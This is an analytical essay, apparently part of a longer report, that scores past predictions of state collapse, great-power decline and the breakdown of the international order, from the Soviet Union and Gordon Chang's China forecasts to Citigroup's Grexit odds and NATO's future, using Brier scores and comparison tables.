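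The New York Review of Books complained that one could use Kuran's theory to predict "anything and its opposite or nothing at all". That is fair for any particular revolution, since one can always choose thresholds afterwards that fit what happened. The sociologists Macy and Evtushenko mention crime sprees, booing audiences and failed share offerings among the surprises that researchers have studied with related models, and a theory that fits so many events does not narrow down what will happen. Kuran also chose his first three revolutions because they had been surprises. But he did commit to one general claim, that people inside such a revolution would be as surprised as outsiders, and the East German poll supports it.

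His theory fits Leipzig and Prague better than Moscow, because change in the Soviet Union began at the top and depended less on crowds than on decisions by a small number of officials. The New York Review of Books argues that only the Communist Party had held the country together, and that Gorbachev could not reform the economy without weakening the party. But officials and soldiers have thresholds too. *The Soviet Union's flag came down for the last time today 1991*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It!, describes how a KGB unit refused orders to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, during the August coup, and how senior commanders then began to change sides.

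### Seeing weakness without seeing the date

A researcher who could secretly interview everyone in town A would learn that it was one step from revolt and which two people mattered. She still wouldn't know whether one of them would become a little less afraid next week or in ten years. Real forecasters know far less, because governments that people fear rarely publish honest polls. In communist Czechoslovakia, every issue of the official bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to pollsters not to show it even to their friends.

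Forecasters could see indirect signs of trouble, such as infant deaths, a stalled economy and officials who no longer believed in the official ideas. Todd, Moynihan and Collins concluded from such signs that the Soviet Union was fragile, but the signs didn't show how close it was to breaking, which also depended on what its leaders chose to do. The sociologist Daniel Bell had similarly thought in 1958 that scholars could chart slow social processes and sometimes say where they would end, but would often fail to predict rulers' decisions. Lipset and Bence think specialists should at least have described the conditions of the 1980s in a way that allowed for the possibility of collapse, and that seems a fair standard.

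A forecaster who saw the Soviet Union's weakness might have said in 1970 that it had a 3% chance of collapsing in any given year. That comes to 49% by the end of 1991 (1 − 0.97^22), although survival would still have been the sensible bet each January. On a single question about the whole period, this forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.26 (lower is better), against 1 for a colleague who ruled collapse out. If both had been scored every year instead, their averages would have been 0.044 and 0.045, which would have hidden almost all the difference between them.

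## How have predictions of American, Japanese, Chinese and Russian decline fared?

The Soviet Union collapsed while many Americans thought their own country was in decline. Paul Tsongas, who ran for president in 1992, said the Cold War was over and Japan and Germany had won. Critics call this outlook declinism, the recurring belief that a leading country is permanently losing its power.

Since 1991, none of the four countries (the United States, Japan, China and Russia) has broken up or lost its system of government to a revolution, so every forecast of such a collapse whose date has passed was wrong. Forecasts of relative decline have done better. A country is in relative decline when others grow faster, even if it is getting richer, and this can continue for decades without a collapse.

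### Waves of American pessimism

In the winter of 1988–89, the political scientist Samuel Huntington published a history of fears of American decline in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. According to The American Interest's *Same Old Songs* (2009), he counted four waves of national pessimism since the Second World War before the one then under way. The first followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Later waves followed the Vietnam War, the 1973 oil shock, renewed tension with Moscow in the late 1970s, and the deficits and Japanese competition of the 1980s. The predicted decline did not happen after any of these waves.

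Some of the alarm about American decline rested on bad figures. Phenomenal World's *Histories of Decline* (2026) recounts that after Sputnik, various experts claimed the Soviet Union had thousands of intercontinental missiles, about a hundred times the CIA's estimate, which was itself too high. The "missile gap" helped John F. Kennedy win the 1960 election, and he later suspected that he and others had "created a myth". In the 1970s, the economist Charles Kindleberger declared that the dollar was "finished as international money", but it is still the world's main reserve currency.

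Huntington was partly answering Paul Kennedy, a British historian at Yale, whose *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) became a surprise bestseller. Kennedy argued from five centuries of history that military power depends on economic strength in the long run. In his account, a leading state takes on commitments while it is rich and keeps them as its share of world production shrinks. It then has to spend so much on defence that its economy falls further behind. Kennedy wrote that the United States "now runs the risk" of this "imperial overstretch", as quoted in Automatic Ballpoint's *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*.

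That was a warning with no date, and American Heritage noted at the time that the book did not predict inevitable doom. Kennedy expected America's relative position to keep eroding and wanted its leaders to ensure this happened slowly and smoothly. He did not think the Soviet Union was close to collapse either.

The overstretch Kennedy feared has not happened in the United States, where defence spending has fallen from more than 6% of output when he wrote to about 3% now. His description fits Russia better, since its military spending reached 7.5% of output in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks it. Kennedy was closer to right about relative decline, although China gained most, not Japan. In an essay written 35 years later and excerpted by the history site Bunk, he said that China threatened American primacy in a way that neither the Soviet Union nor Japan ever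 had.

The German publisher Josef Joffe attacked the whole tradition in *The Myth of America's Decline* (2013). *The Canard of Decline* (The American Interest, 2013) sets out the argument that declinism is a morality tale that people tell to change behaviour and that no evidence can refute. That is a fair description of some declinists, but a forecaster who wants to change behaviour can still be right. Joffe's subtitle refers to "a half century of false prophecies", so his book has the same selection problem as Mueller's collection of nuclear alarms.

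### The end of America by 2010, or by 2020

Emmanuel Todd, who had been largely right about the Soviet Union, predicted American decline in *After the Empire* (2002). He argued that Americans had come to depend on the rest of the world for goods and capital, and that their government fought weak states such as Iraq to look indispensable. He expected Europe, Russia and Japan to draw together, leaving America as one power among several. He set no firm deadline. More than two decades later, the United States still runs a trade deficit without the crisis he foresaw, and most of Europe has broken with Russia over Ukraine.

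Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist, predicted in 1980 that the Soviet empire would fall within ten years. In 2000 he gave the American empire twenty-five years, then cut that to twenty after George W. Bush became president, which made the deadline 2020. By "empire" he meant the arrangements through which foreign elites served American interests. He was not predicting that the country would break up, and he thought the American republic might do better without those arrangements. At the end of 2020 the United States still had its alliances in Europe and Asia and its bases around the world, so Galtung was wrong on any ordinary reading. His original date of 2025 has also passed.

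Igor Panarin, a former KGB analyst who taught Russian diplomats, was much more precise. He said that the United States would split into six parts around the end of June 2010, after a civil war, and that Alaska would return to Russia. In December 2008 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the odds were 55 to 45 in favour. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.30, little worse than the 0.26 that Allison got for his forecasts of nuclear terrorism. Panarin's penalty is small because he stayed close to 50%, but a forecast of 1% would have scored 0.0001.

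Todd and Galtung each correctly predicted the fall of one superpower, then wrongly predicted the fall of the other. Two people are too few to prove anything, but their record fits Denrell and Fang's finding that correctly predicting one extreme event can be a poor sign of judgement.

### What Turchin forecast

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history at the University of Connecticut, has a better claim to success. In February 2010 he wrote to the journal *Nature* that America and western Europe would probably see "growing instability" over the next decade. He added that several cycles looked set to peak "in the years around 2020", but that societies could avert disaster by improving wellbeing and reducing inequality. The Conclave's *How to avoid a civil war by the man who predicted Trump* quotes these lines, which are more modest than the headline. Turchin did not forecast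 a civil war, a break-up or the loss of America's rank.

He already had a working computer model of the United States, as Turchin explained in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (2020). It multiplies three quantities:

political stress = mass mobilisation × elite competition × state distress

Mass mobilisation rises when wages fall behind output per person and when a larger share of people live in cities or are in their twenties. Elite competition rises when more people chase a limited supply of high incomes and government posts. State distress is public debt as a share of output, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. Because the model multiplies these terms, moderate changes compound. If wages fell by a fifth relative to output per person and distrust rose from 60% to 75%, stress would rise by 56% (1.25 × 1.25) with everything else held fixed.

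Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked the prediction against an archive of political events that ran to 2018. Riots and anti-government demonstrations became about ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010. Britain followed the same pattern, and France, Italy and Spain also had sharp increases. The prediction was a real success because violent unrest had been declining in these countries for 25 to 40 years, and a forecast that extended the trend would have predicted calm.

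But the letter included no test of its prediction, and Turchin helped to choose one a decade later. That test counted a peaceful demonstration by a hundred people as instability. In the United States, such demonstrations were five times as common as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated the unrest of the 1960s. Turchin and Korotayev left out revolutions, purges and major government crises because these are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend. Their rarity suggests that these countries were far from breaking down.

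There is more doubt about the cause. *The structural-demographic theory revisited* (Georgescu, 2023) tested Turchin's theory on American data. In the theory, an oversupply of workers pushes down relative wages, but Georgescu reports that automation explains 63% of the variation in wages between 1980 and 2016, and labour supply only about 11%. The model also predicts that elite incomes will eventually fall as elites multiply, but in the data they rose. The similar timing in five countries could point to a shared cause, such as the financial crisis of 2008. The 2026 review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found that only two of the 35 works devoted mainly to the theory set out to test it. One is Georgescu's, and the other is Turchin and Korotayev's assessment of Turchin's own forecast.

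### Japan as number one

Herman Kahn, who had warned of a nuclear cataclysm in 1960, predicted in *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970) that Japan would be the world's leading economy by 2000. Japan came closest in 1995, when a strong yen raised its output to just over 70% of America's. By 2000 the share had fallen to about half.

Fear of Japan went well beyond economics. Robert Noyce, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, said his Japanese competitors were "out to slit our throats", and *The Coming War with Japan* was a bestseller in 1991. Huntington had already rejected the idea that Japan could become a near competitor. He saw signs that its growth model was reaching its limits about a year before Japanese share prices began to crash. By the late 1990s the United States had 35% of the world's high-tech production and Japan had 21%.

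Japan's share of world output has fallen from about 18% in 1995 to under 4%. That is a much steeper relative decline than any the United States has had, and the people who feared Japan in the 1980s did not predict it. But Japan remains a rich and stable democracy, so its decline has not been a collapse.

### China overtaking, and China collapsing

Some forecasters expected China to overtake the United States too soon, and others wrongly expected its government to fall.

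A review of Joffe's book from the Hoover Institution lists three predictions of when China would become the largest economy. The OECD said it could happen as soon as 2016, the chief economist of the bank Standard Chartered said 2020, and the US National Intelligence Council said 2030. The OECD compared economies at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for what money buys in each country, and China did take the lead on that measure in the mid-2010s. At market exchange rates it still has not, so the Standard Chartered prediction was wrong and the 2030 prediction is still open.

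Forecasters have since moved the date later. In Aylward, Engelke and colleagues' *Welcome to 2036* (2026), the economists Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin report that Bloomberg moved its forecast from the early 2030s to the mid-2040s. In 2019 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected that China would grow by 5.5% and the United States by 1.6% in 2024. China actually grew by 5% and the United States by 2.8%, so the IMF's larger error was in its US forecast.

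Lipsky and Yin calculate that at 2025 growth rates China's economy would pass America's in 2041. That date depends heavily on China's official statistics, and some sceptics think its economy grew by as little as 2.5% in 2025. China's output is now about 65% of America's, so if it were growing only half a percentage point a year faster, catching up would take more than eighty years.

Gordon Chang, an American lawyer and writer, made the best-known forecast of China's collapse. In *Chang's Reply*, a defence of his book *The Coming Collapse of China*, Chang (2001) wrote that the Communist regime would fall "within a decade and maybe within five years". He expected membership of the World Trade Organization to expose China's weak state firms and banks to ruinous competition just as untested leaders took over. He also thought that people were hiding their true opinions, and that text messages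 could suddenly bring out a crowd, as they had that year in the Philippines. Much of his argument resembles Kuran's theory of surprise revolutions, but Chang, unlike Kuran, predicted when the regime would fall.

China's exports boomed after it joined the trade body, and the change of leaders went smoothly. The party was still in power in October 2011, and Chang had called its fall inevitable, so his forecast gets a Brier score of 1. That December he admitted the mistake in *Foreign Policy* magazine, said he was only a year out, and predicted that the party would fall in 2012. That forecast also scores 1. *Is China Cracking Up* (American Diplomacy, 2015) reported that he was still predicting the party's fall but changing the date. In 2015 David Shambaugh, a leading American scholar of China, also predicted the end of party rule, but he gave no date. Each of Chang's expired deadlines should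 count as a separate miss, because the party's fall in 2030 would not make his 2001 forecast right.

### Will Russia break up?

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed more than 160 strategists and professional forecasters of global trends for its *Global Foresight 2023 survey* (2023), during the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. Forty per cent expected Russia to break up by 2033 through revolution, civil war or political disintegration, and 46% expected it either to break up or to become a failed state. In June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin mutinied and sent troops towards Moscow, but he called them off within a day.

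The share expecting a break-up within ten years then fell to 30% in the survey published in 2025 and rose to 36% in the latest one, which Aylward and colleagues report. Its 447 respondents were looking ahead to 2036.

These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If the 36% all thought a break-up more likely than not, and everyone else thought it less likely, the group's average probability could be anything from 18% to 68%. If we treat the original 40% as a probability anyway, it implies a risk of about 5% a year, and so an 82% chance that Russia would still be in one piece after four years. Russia is still in one piece, but that is almost no evidence yet of whether the forecast was sensible. If Russia survives until the deadline, a 40% forecast will score 0.16.

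### Slow decline and sudden collapse

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn, 1970 | Japan becomes the leading economy | 2000 | Wrong |
| Kennedy, 1987 | America's relative position erodes, with a risk of overstretch | None | Partly right, as a judgement |
| Galtung, 2000–01 | The American empire ends | 2020, at first 2025 | Wrong |
| Chang, 2001 | Communist rule in China collapses | 2011 | Wrong. Brier score 1 |
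| Todd, 2002 | America becomes one power among several | None firm | Mostly wrong so far, as a judgement |
| Panarin, 2008 | 55% chance that the United States breaks up | Mid-2010 | Wrong. Brier score 0.30 |
| Turchin, 2010 | Growing instability in America and western Europe | 2020 | Right, on measures chosen later |
| Chang, 2011 | Communist rule in China collapses | 2012 | Wrong. Brier score 1 |
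| OECD | China becomes the largest economy | As soon as 2016 | Right at purchasing power parity, wrong at market rates |
| Standard Chartered | China becomes the largest economy | 2020 | Wrong |
| Atlantic Council survey, 2023 | Russia breaks up (40% of respondents) | 2033 | Open |
| Atlantic Council survey, 2026 | China is the top economic power (58%); Russia breaks up (36%) | 2036 | Open |

Relative decline is easier to measure than the end of an empire. The next table gives shares of world output at market exchange rates. The 2026 figures are IMF projections from Irina Kovalenko's article *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*, and the earlier ones are approximate. The last column is from SIPRI's *World Military Expenditure 2025* (2026).

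| | Output, 1987 | Output, 2001 | Output, 2026 | Military spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28% | 31% | 26% | 33% |
| China | 2% | 4% | 17% | 12% |
| Japan | 15% | 13% | 4% | 2.2% |
| Russia | n/a | 1% | 2% | 6.6% |

China's share of world output has risen by about fifteen percentage points since Kennedy's book came out, while the American share has fallen by about two and Japan's by eleven. Small changes in these shares mean little, because exchange rates affect them. America's share fell from about a third in 1985 to 28% two years later, mostly because the dollar weakened. Estimates of total world output change too. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put it at $126.3 trillion for 2026, up from the $123.6 trillion used in the table.

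American relative decline is clearer in military spending. The United States accounted for about 43% of the world total in 2010 and a third in 2025, although it still spent 2.8 times as much as China. In 2025 American spending fell by 7.5% while China's rose by 7.4%, according to SIPRI. If both countries continued at those rates, China would draw level in 2032, but that projection is based on a single year's change.

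### Do warnings prevent decline?

Huntington thought the pessimists were wrong but useful. "The declinists play an indispensable role in preventing what they are predicting," he wrote, and he doubted that America would decline as long as its public regularly feared it would. If he was right, the predictions failed because they warned people in time to prevent the decline, and we should not hold that failure against the people who made them.

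The Sputnik scare may have made America stronger, but the forecast that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States would probably have failed anyway. The scare won support for more military and public investment, and a long boom followed the sluggish 1950s. But Soviet growth slowed for reasons that had little to do with American policy, and the missiles that were supposed to give Moscow its lead did not exist.

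The same is true of Japan, whose boom ended when its own share and property prices crashed. A defender of Huntington could reply that American worries about trade led to the 1985 agreement to raise the yen's value, and that Japan's low interest rates afterwards fed the bubble. That argument is more serious, but few of the people warning about Japan had anything like it in mind.

Huntington's rule is also hard to test, because a recovery can be credited to public worry and a decline blamed on complacency. The late 1990s are some evidence against its simple form, since America's share of world output was rising while there was little talk of decline. Phenomenal World replies that trouble was building unnoticed, and points out that American manufacturing output more than doubled between 1975 and 2000 but has fallen slightly since. It also argues that fear of decline can no longer bring renewal,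 because Huntington's theory relied on open politics and a competitive economy, both now in doubt. In 2014 Tom Donilon, a former national security adviser, was still quoting Huntington's rule for reassurance. Two years later Donald Trump won the presidency, which many in Washington took as a verdict on the economic model they had defended.

False alarms have costs as well. The missile gap helped to justify a military build-up against a threat that was mostly imaginary.

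### The opposite mistake

People who believed that American dominance would last have also made bad predictions. In July 1998 the economist Rudi Dornbusch wrote of the American boom, "This expansion will run forever." A recession began in March 2001. Huntington had anticipated this kind of error in his 1989 essay *The Errors of Endism*. He observed that the theory of American decline had given way within a year to "endism", whose central claim was that bad things were coming to an end.

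The Hoover review of Joffe's book says that China "will never overtake" the United States. Such a forecast can never be confirmed, because it could still fail later. Lind (2014), in another review of the book, *The Myth of America's Triumph*, concluded that the declinists were wrong but so were many of their critics. Joffe grants that failed prophecies do not prove that decline will never come. He cites Rudyard Kipling, who wrote an elegy for the British Empire at its height in 1897 and was, by Joffe's reckoning, only twenty years early.

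Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has not happened in n tries as 1/(n + 2), gives a crude estimate here. After five waves of declinism that all proved wrong, the sixth has one chance in seven of being right. The rule applies only if the waves are comparable, and they may not be. The Soviet economy was weaker than it looked and Japan had half of America's population, while China has four times America's population and already makes up a sixth of the world economy.

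Most of the Atlantic Council's respondents expect a less dramatic outcome than either side in this argument predicts. Only 7% think the United States will be the dominant power in 2036, and 4% think China will. But nearly three-quarters expect the United States to still have the strongest military.

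## How have predictions that the international order would break down fared?

Alliances, borders and trade rules can break down without any large state collapsing, and they can survive a superpower's collapse. Since 1989 forecasters have predicted the end of peace in Europe, of NATO, of the euro and of the "liberal order", the system of open trade, fixed borders and collective defence that the United States and its allies built after 1945. Few said what events would prove them right. Some outcomes are easy enough to check, such as who belongs to an alliance or a currency union, whether major powers are fighting each other, how much of the world's currency reserves is in dollars, and whether a trade court is hearing cases. A forecast can be right about some of these and wrong about others.

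### Mearsheimer's violent Europe

In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer dissented from what a New Statesman (2023) profile called "the prevailing optimism". As a realist, he thinks states compete for security because no higher authority protects them. He recalled in *Why Is Europe Peaceful Today?* (2010) that he had expected American troops to follow Soviet troops home and Europe's major powers to start competing with one another as a result. He also predicted that Europe's next forty-five years would be less violent than the forty-five before the Cold War, but much more violent than the Cold War. In *Primed for Peace*, Stephen Van Evera, who made the opposite forecast that winter, called him a "qualified pessimist" for that reason.

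Mearsheimer wrongly predicted that American troops would leave Europe. He admitted that they had stayed, and argued that they were the main reason Europe had been peaceful, since Washington would not tolerate a war between two NATO members. He said nobody could know whether his theory was right until the troops had left and NATO had disbanded. That is a fair test, but it can't be carried out while the troops stay.

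Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made his pessimism look better. How much better depends on the test.

| Test of the 1990 forecast | By late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| American troops leave Western Europe | Still there | Wrong |
| Western Europe's major powers compete for security | Still allies | Wrong |
| Major powers fight each other in Europe | Russia is fighting Ukraine, which the West has armed | Wrong, unless arming one side counts |
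| 1990–2035 is more violent than 1945–90 | The wars in Yugoslavia and Ukraine have almost certainly killed more people already | Right |

The last prediction came true, but for the wrong reason. War broke out in Europe even though NATO had expanded and American troops had stayed. Mearsheimer blames the attempt to bring Ukraine into the alliance, while most Western governments blame Vladimir Putin's ambitions, but neither explanation involves an American withdrawal. Mearsheimer deserves more credit for a 1993 article arguing that Ukraine should keep the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. Ukraine had given them up by 1996.

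Mearsheimer (2025) has since made a new forecast. In *Europe's Bleak Future*, a speech in Brussels, he predicted that Europe would become even less stable. He thought American troops were increasingly likely to leave, because the United States needs its forces to contain China and is committed to defending Israel. He gave no date. If the troops leave, the new forecast will look right, but that won't vindicate the old one, which was about what would follow a Soviet withdrawal.

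### NATO's numbered years

Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1993 that NATO's years were numbered, though its days were not. He reasoned that states form alliances against an enemy, and NATO had lost its enemy. This forecast is easier to check than his 1983 claim that a world war was practically impossible. Risse-Kappen agreed that Waltz's theory implied NATO would wither away, but he thought realism in general was too indeterminate to predict whether the alliance would last. NATO's survival therefore counts more against Waltz's theory than against realism in general.

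By 2000 NATO had admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Waltz acknowledged that he had expected the alliance to dwindle and disappear, but wrote, "In a basic sense, the expectation has been borne out." He argued that NATO was no longer a real guarantee, because nobody could say whom it protected its members from. Its main European members had announced large cuts to their forces in July 1990 without waiting for a common plan. He thought NATO remained only as a means for the United States to control Europe's foreign and military policy.

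This argument had some merit, but it replaced the test of whether NATO still exists with the test of whether it still serves its old purpose. Waltz was plainly wrong on the first test, since NATO had 16 members when the Cold War ended and has 32 now. He had a reasonable case on the second in 2000, but it no longer held in 2022, when Finland and Sweden applied to join for protection against Russia.

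The same 1993 article, *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (reissued in 2008), named Germany or a West European state, Japan, and China as candidates for great-power rank, but only China reached it.

### The end of history and the coming anarchy

The best-known optimist was Francis Fukuyama, then a US State Department official. In 1989 he suggested that the world might be seeing "the universalization of Western liberal democracy as the final form of human government". He also expected much of the Third World to remain "a terrain of conflict for many years to come", though people often treat any later war as a refutation. In the 2010 lecture, Mearsheimer noted this caveat and said he knew of nobody who seriously disputed democracy's triumph in Western Europe. By 2025 he was calling Fukuyama's argument "dead wrong", reading it as a claim that democracy was destined to spread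 and bring peace.

Judged by the number of democracies, Fukuyama's prediction did well in the 1990s and has done badly since the mid-2000s. It holds up much better when judged by whether another ideology has won a worldwide following like the one communism once had. The prediction gets no score because he set no date, and a claim about the final form of government could always come true later.

Robert Kaplan, an American journalist, made the opposite prediction in *The Atlantic Monthly* in February 1994. His article "The Coming Anarchy" began with West Africa, where he saw crime, disease, overpopulation and scarcity weakening governments, and he expected other regions to follow. He wrote that the future map of the world would be an "ever-mutating representation of chaos". He gave no deadline either, but we can count how many states have broken up since. East Timor, Montenegro, Kosovo and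 South Sudan have declared or won independence, which is far fewer new states in thirty-two years than the collapse of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had produced in the previous three.

Kaplan was right that some governments would lose control of much of their territory, as happened in Libya and parts of the Sahel, but his forecast about the world's borders appears to have been wrong. In West Africa, wars continued in Sierra Leone until 2002 and in Liberia until 2003, and another began in the Ivory Coast, yet none of these states broke up.

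### A 90% chance of Grexit

Forecasts about the euro are much easier to score, because bank economists gave probabilities and dates. Greece could not pay its debts after 2010 and depended on loans from other euro members, who demanded spending cuts in return. Citigroup's economists, led by Willem Buiter, repeatedly estimated the chance of "Grexit", their term for Greece leaving the euro.

| Forecast | Chance of Greek exit | Latest deadline | Brier score |
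|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2012 | 50% | August 2013 | 0.25 |
| 26 July 2012 | 90% | January 2014 | 0.81 |
| October 2012 | 60% | April 2014 | 0.36 |

Greece stayed in the euro. The February figure in Citigroup's *Rising Risks of Greek Euro Area Exit* (2012) was already up from 25–30%, because the economists thought creditors were losing patience. In June, after Greece elected a coalition willing to carry out most of the cuts, Buiter wrote in *Race to Save the Euro Would Follow 'GREXIT'* (2012) that this "greatly lessens the risk of early Grexit". Five weeks later he put the chance of exit at 90%, which implies a risk of about 12% a month for eighteen months.

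The economists also gave inconsistent accounts of their own forecasts. In July they said they were raising their estimate from 50–75%, according to CNNMoney (2012). But when they cut it in October, they wrote that they had held the 90% view since May, in a passage reproduced by Calculated Risk (2012), in *Alphaville*.

They were also unlucky. The 90% forecast appeared on the day that Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro (Hern 2012, *Don't forget the eurozone*). Borrowing costs in southern Europe fell sharply afterwards. Citigroup's economists still put the chance at 60% in October, more than two months after his promise, so bad luck could excuse only the earlier forecast. Greece did come close to leaving in the summer of 2015, well after all three deadlines.

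Citigroup never forecast the end of the euro. In its July report, it correctly predicted that every other country would stay in and that the euro area would be in recession that year and the next. It wrongly predicted that other members would have to rescue both Spain and Italy by the end of 2012. Spain took loans for its banks, but Italy needed no rescue.

Central banks did not manage their reserves as if the euro was about to break up. The euro's share of world reserves rose from 24.9% to 25% in the second quarter of 2012, although emerging economies cut their euro holdings, according to ForexLive's *Dollar losses ground as reserve currency* (2012). The number of countries using the euro has since grown from 17 to 21, and none has left.

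### Obituaries for the liberal order

In 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump, who had called NATO obsolete. The organisers of the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of leaders and officials, titled their next report "Post-Truth, Post-West, Post-Order?" In 2018 Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published an article titled "Liberal World Order, R.I.P." The Munich organisers called their 2020 report "Westlessness", their word for a West that no longer agrees on what it stands for.

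By most tests, these predictions were premature. Britain left the EU in January 2020, but no other member state followed. The United States stayed in NATO throughout Trump's first term, and the major powers did not fight one another.

The exception is the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rulings were binding on governments. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear a case. The body was still out of action at the start of 2026. A government that loses a case can now avoid the ruling by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal. A prediction in 2016 that the rules of world trade would lose their enforcement would have come true within four years.

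### "A rupture, not a transition"

The claims became stronger in Trump's second term, and some came from heads of government. Marco Rubio, soon to be US secretary of state, told senators in January 2025 that the postwar order was "not just obsolete" but a weapon that others were using against America. A year later Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the world was "in the midst of a rupture, not a transition" (Carney 2026, in *Davos 2026*). He said that great powers were using tariffs and supply chains as weapons, that the WTO and the UN were under threat, and that "the old order is not coming back". The historian Adam Tooze called the speech by far the weightiest response from any head of government, and traced how Carney had moved from "transition" to "rupture" since 2019 (Tooze 2026, in *From transition to rupture*).

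Carney was describing the present more than forecasting, and he did not say what would prove him wrong. If "rupture" means that the United States has stopped upholding rules it used to defend, he was right when he spoke. If it means that the order will collapse within a decade, the claim cannot be judged until about 2036. His statement that the old order will not return is a forecast, and it would be wrong if, for example, a later US government dropped the tariffs and let the WTO appoint judges again.

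Carney's policies suggest the milder meaning. In the same speech he called Canada's commitment to NATO's mutual defence clause "unwavering" and listed trade agreements he was negotiating with India, Southeast Asia and South America. He also said that the old order had always been "partially false", because the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them. If so, there was less of an order to rupture. Jimmy Jean, chief economist of the Canadian bank Desjardins, found the speech compelling but thought its ambiguities weakened it (Jean 2026, in *A “Rupture”*).

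Three weeks later, in the latest Munich Security Report, *Under Destruction*, Bunde, Eisentraut and colleagues (2026) wrote that the US-led order is being demolished, chiefly by the United States, which built it. They cited US tariffs that break WTO rules and apply to nearly every country, threats against Greenland and Panama, the seizure of Venezuela's president, and a decision in January 2026 to leave 66 international organisations. They think events have borne out the "Westlessness" warning, and quote the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, calling the West "merely a geographical label".

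"Under destruction" describes a process, so a forecaster would need to say what will be gone and by when. The figure of 66 is a poor measure by itself because many of those organisations are small, though one is the main UN climate treaty, and Washington still supports key UN bodies and the nuclear inspectorate. Budgets are a better measure. The Munich Security Conference lists projected cuts of 34% in a single year at the World Food Programme and 17% at the UN refugee agency, but 9% over two years at the World Health Organization and 2.5% at the Food and Agriculture Organization.

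### Eroding or collapsing?

The last column below is one possible set of thresholds for anyone who wants to turn "rupture" into a forecast.

| Test | 2012 | 2026 | Collapse by 2036 would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members | 28 | 32 | The United States leaves |
| EU members | 27 | 27 | France or Germany leaves |
| Euro members | 17 | 21 | A large member leaves |
| Dollar's share of reserves | 62% | 57% | Below 40% |
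| WTO appeals body | Working | Not working since 2019 | The United States, China or the EU leaves the WTO |
| War between the United States, China and Russia | None | None | Any two go to war |

None of the events in the last column has happened, and only two of the six measures have got worse since 2012. Bunde and colleagues also report that many governments have responded to American and Chinese trade practices by signing new agreements based on WTO law, and that NATO's members have agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence by 2035. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that the Munich meeting revealed pressures that had been building for years rather than marking a new era.

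The dollar's decline is especially gradual. Its share of global reserves fell from nearly 71% in 2001 to 56.8% at the end of 2025, the lowest since 1994, according to ProPakistani's *US Dollar’s Share of Global Reserves Falls to 30-Year Low* (2026). At that pace, about 0.6 percentage points a year, it would fall below half in about 2037.

Short-term changes in the dollar's share of reserves can mislead. When the dollar loses value, euros held in reserves are worth more dollars, so the dollar's share falls even if nobody sells dollars. The IMF's *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (2025) shows that this explains most of the fall from 57.8% to 56.3% in the second quarter of 2025. The share even rose slightly in early 2026, after the United States went to war with Iran (Econbrowser's *US Dollar Reserves, US-Iran War +1 Month* (2026)). It was also similarly low in 1994,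 when American power had no rival, so a low share is weak evidence that the international order is breaking down unless other things are changing too.

If governments have been hiding their doubts about the order, which Kuran would call preference falsification, membership figures would give little warning of a sudden break. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, lost no members between 1968 and 1990, then dissolved in 1991. Carney suggested that governments have been hiding such doubts when he retold the Czech dissident Václav Havel's story of a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his window without believing it, and told governments to take their own signs down. But leaving NATO or the WTO has drawbacks that taking down a sign does not, and governments that complain about the order in public are not hiding much of their doubt.

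An early answer is most likely to come from NATO. In April 2026 Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving because allies had not helped him reopen the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war, but he did not announce a withdrawal (Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026)). In June his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, began a six-month review of American forces in Europe (Scripps News' *Hegseth’s Brussels broadside* (2026)). Liana Fix wrote that month that she thought the American pullback was speeding up (Council on Foreign Relations' *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO* (2026)).

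Charles Kupchan, who advised President Obama on Europe, judged in August that NATO was more likely to endure than to collapse (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why NATO and the Transatlantic Bond Will Outlast Trump*, 2026). Most people who want Europe to defend itself still do not propose abolishing NATO. Weiss (2026), for example, calls for a European-run bloc that would be "separable but not separate" from NATO in *Europe’s Growing Need for Self-Reliance in Defense Will Outlast Trump*.

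A partial withdrawal of troops would not fulfil Waltz's forecast or meet Mearsheimer's test. A formal exit from NATO would be unmistakable but slow. The treaty requires a year's notice, and a 2023 US law forbids a president to leave without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. If Trump gave notice now and the courts allowed it, the United States would remain a member until December 2027.

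## What happened when forecasts were recorded and scored, and who did better?

Hardly anyone who predicted the end of NATO, America or the Soviet Union had a forecasting record that others could check. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, began to build such records in the mid-1980s. He recruited some 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They anonymously made about 28,000 predictions (Gardner and Tetlock 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). The project ran for twenty years, and Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

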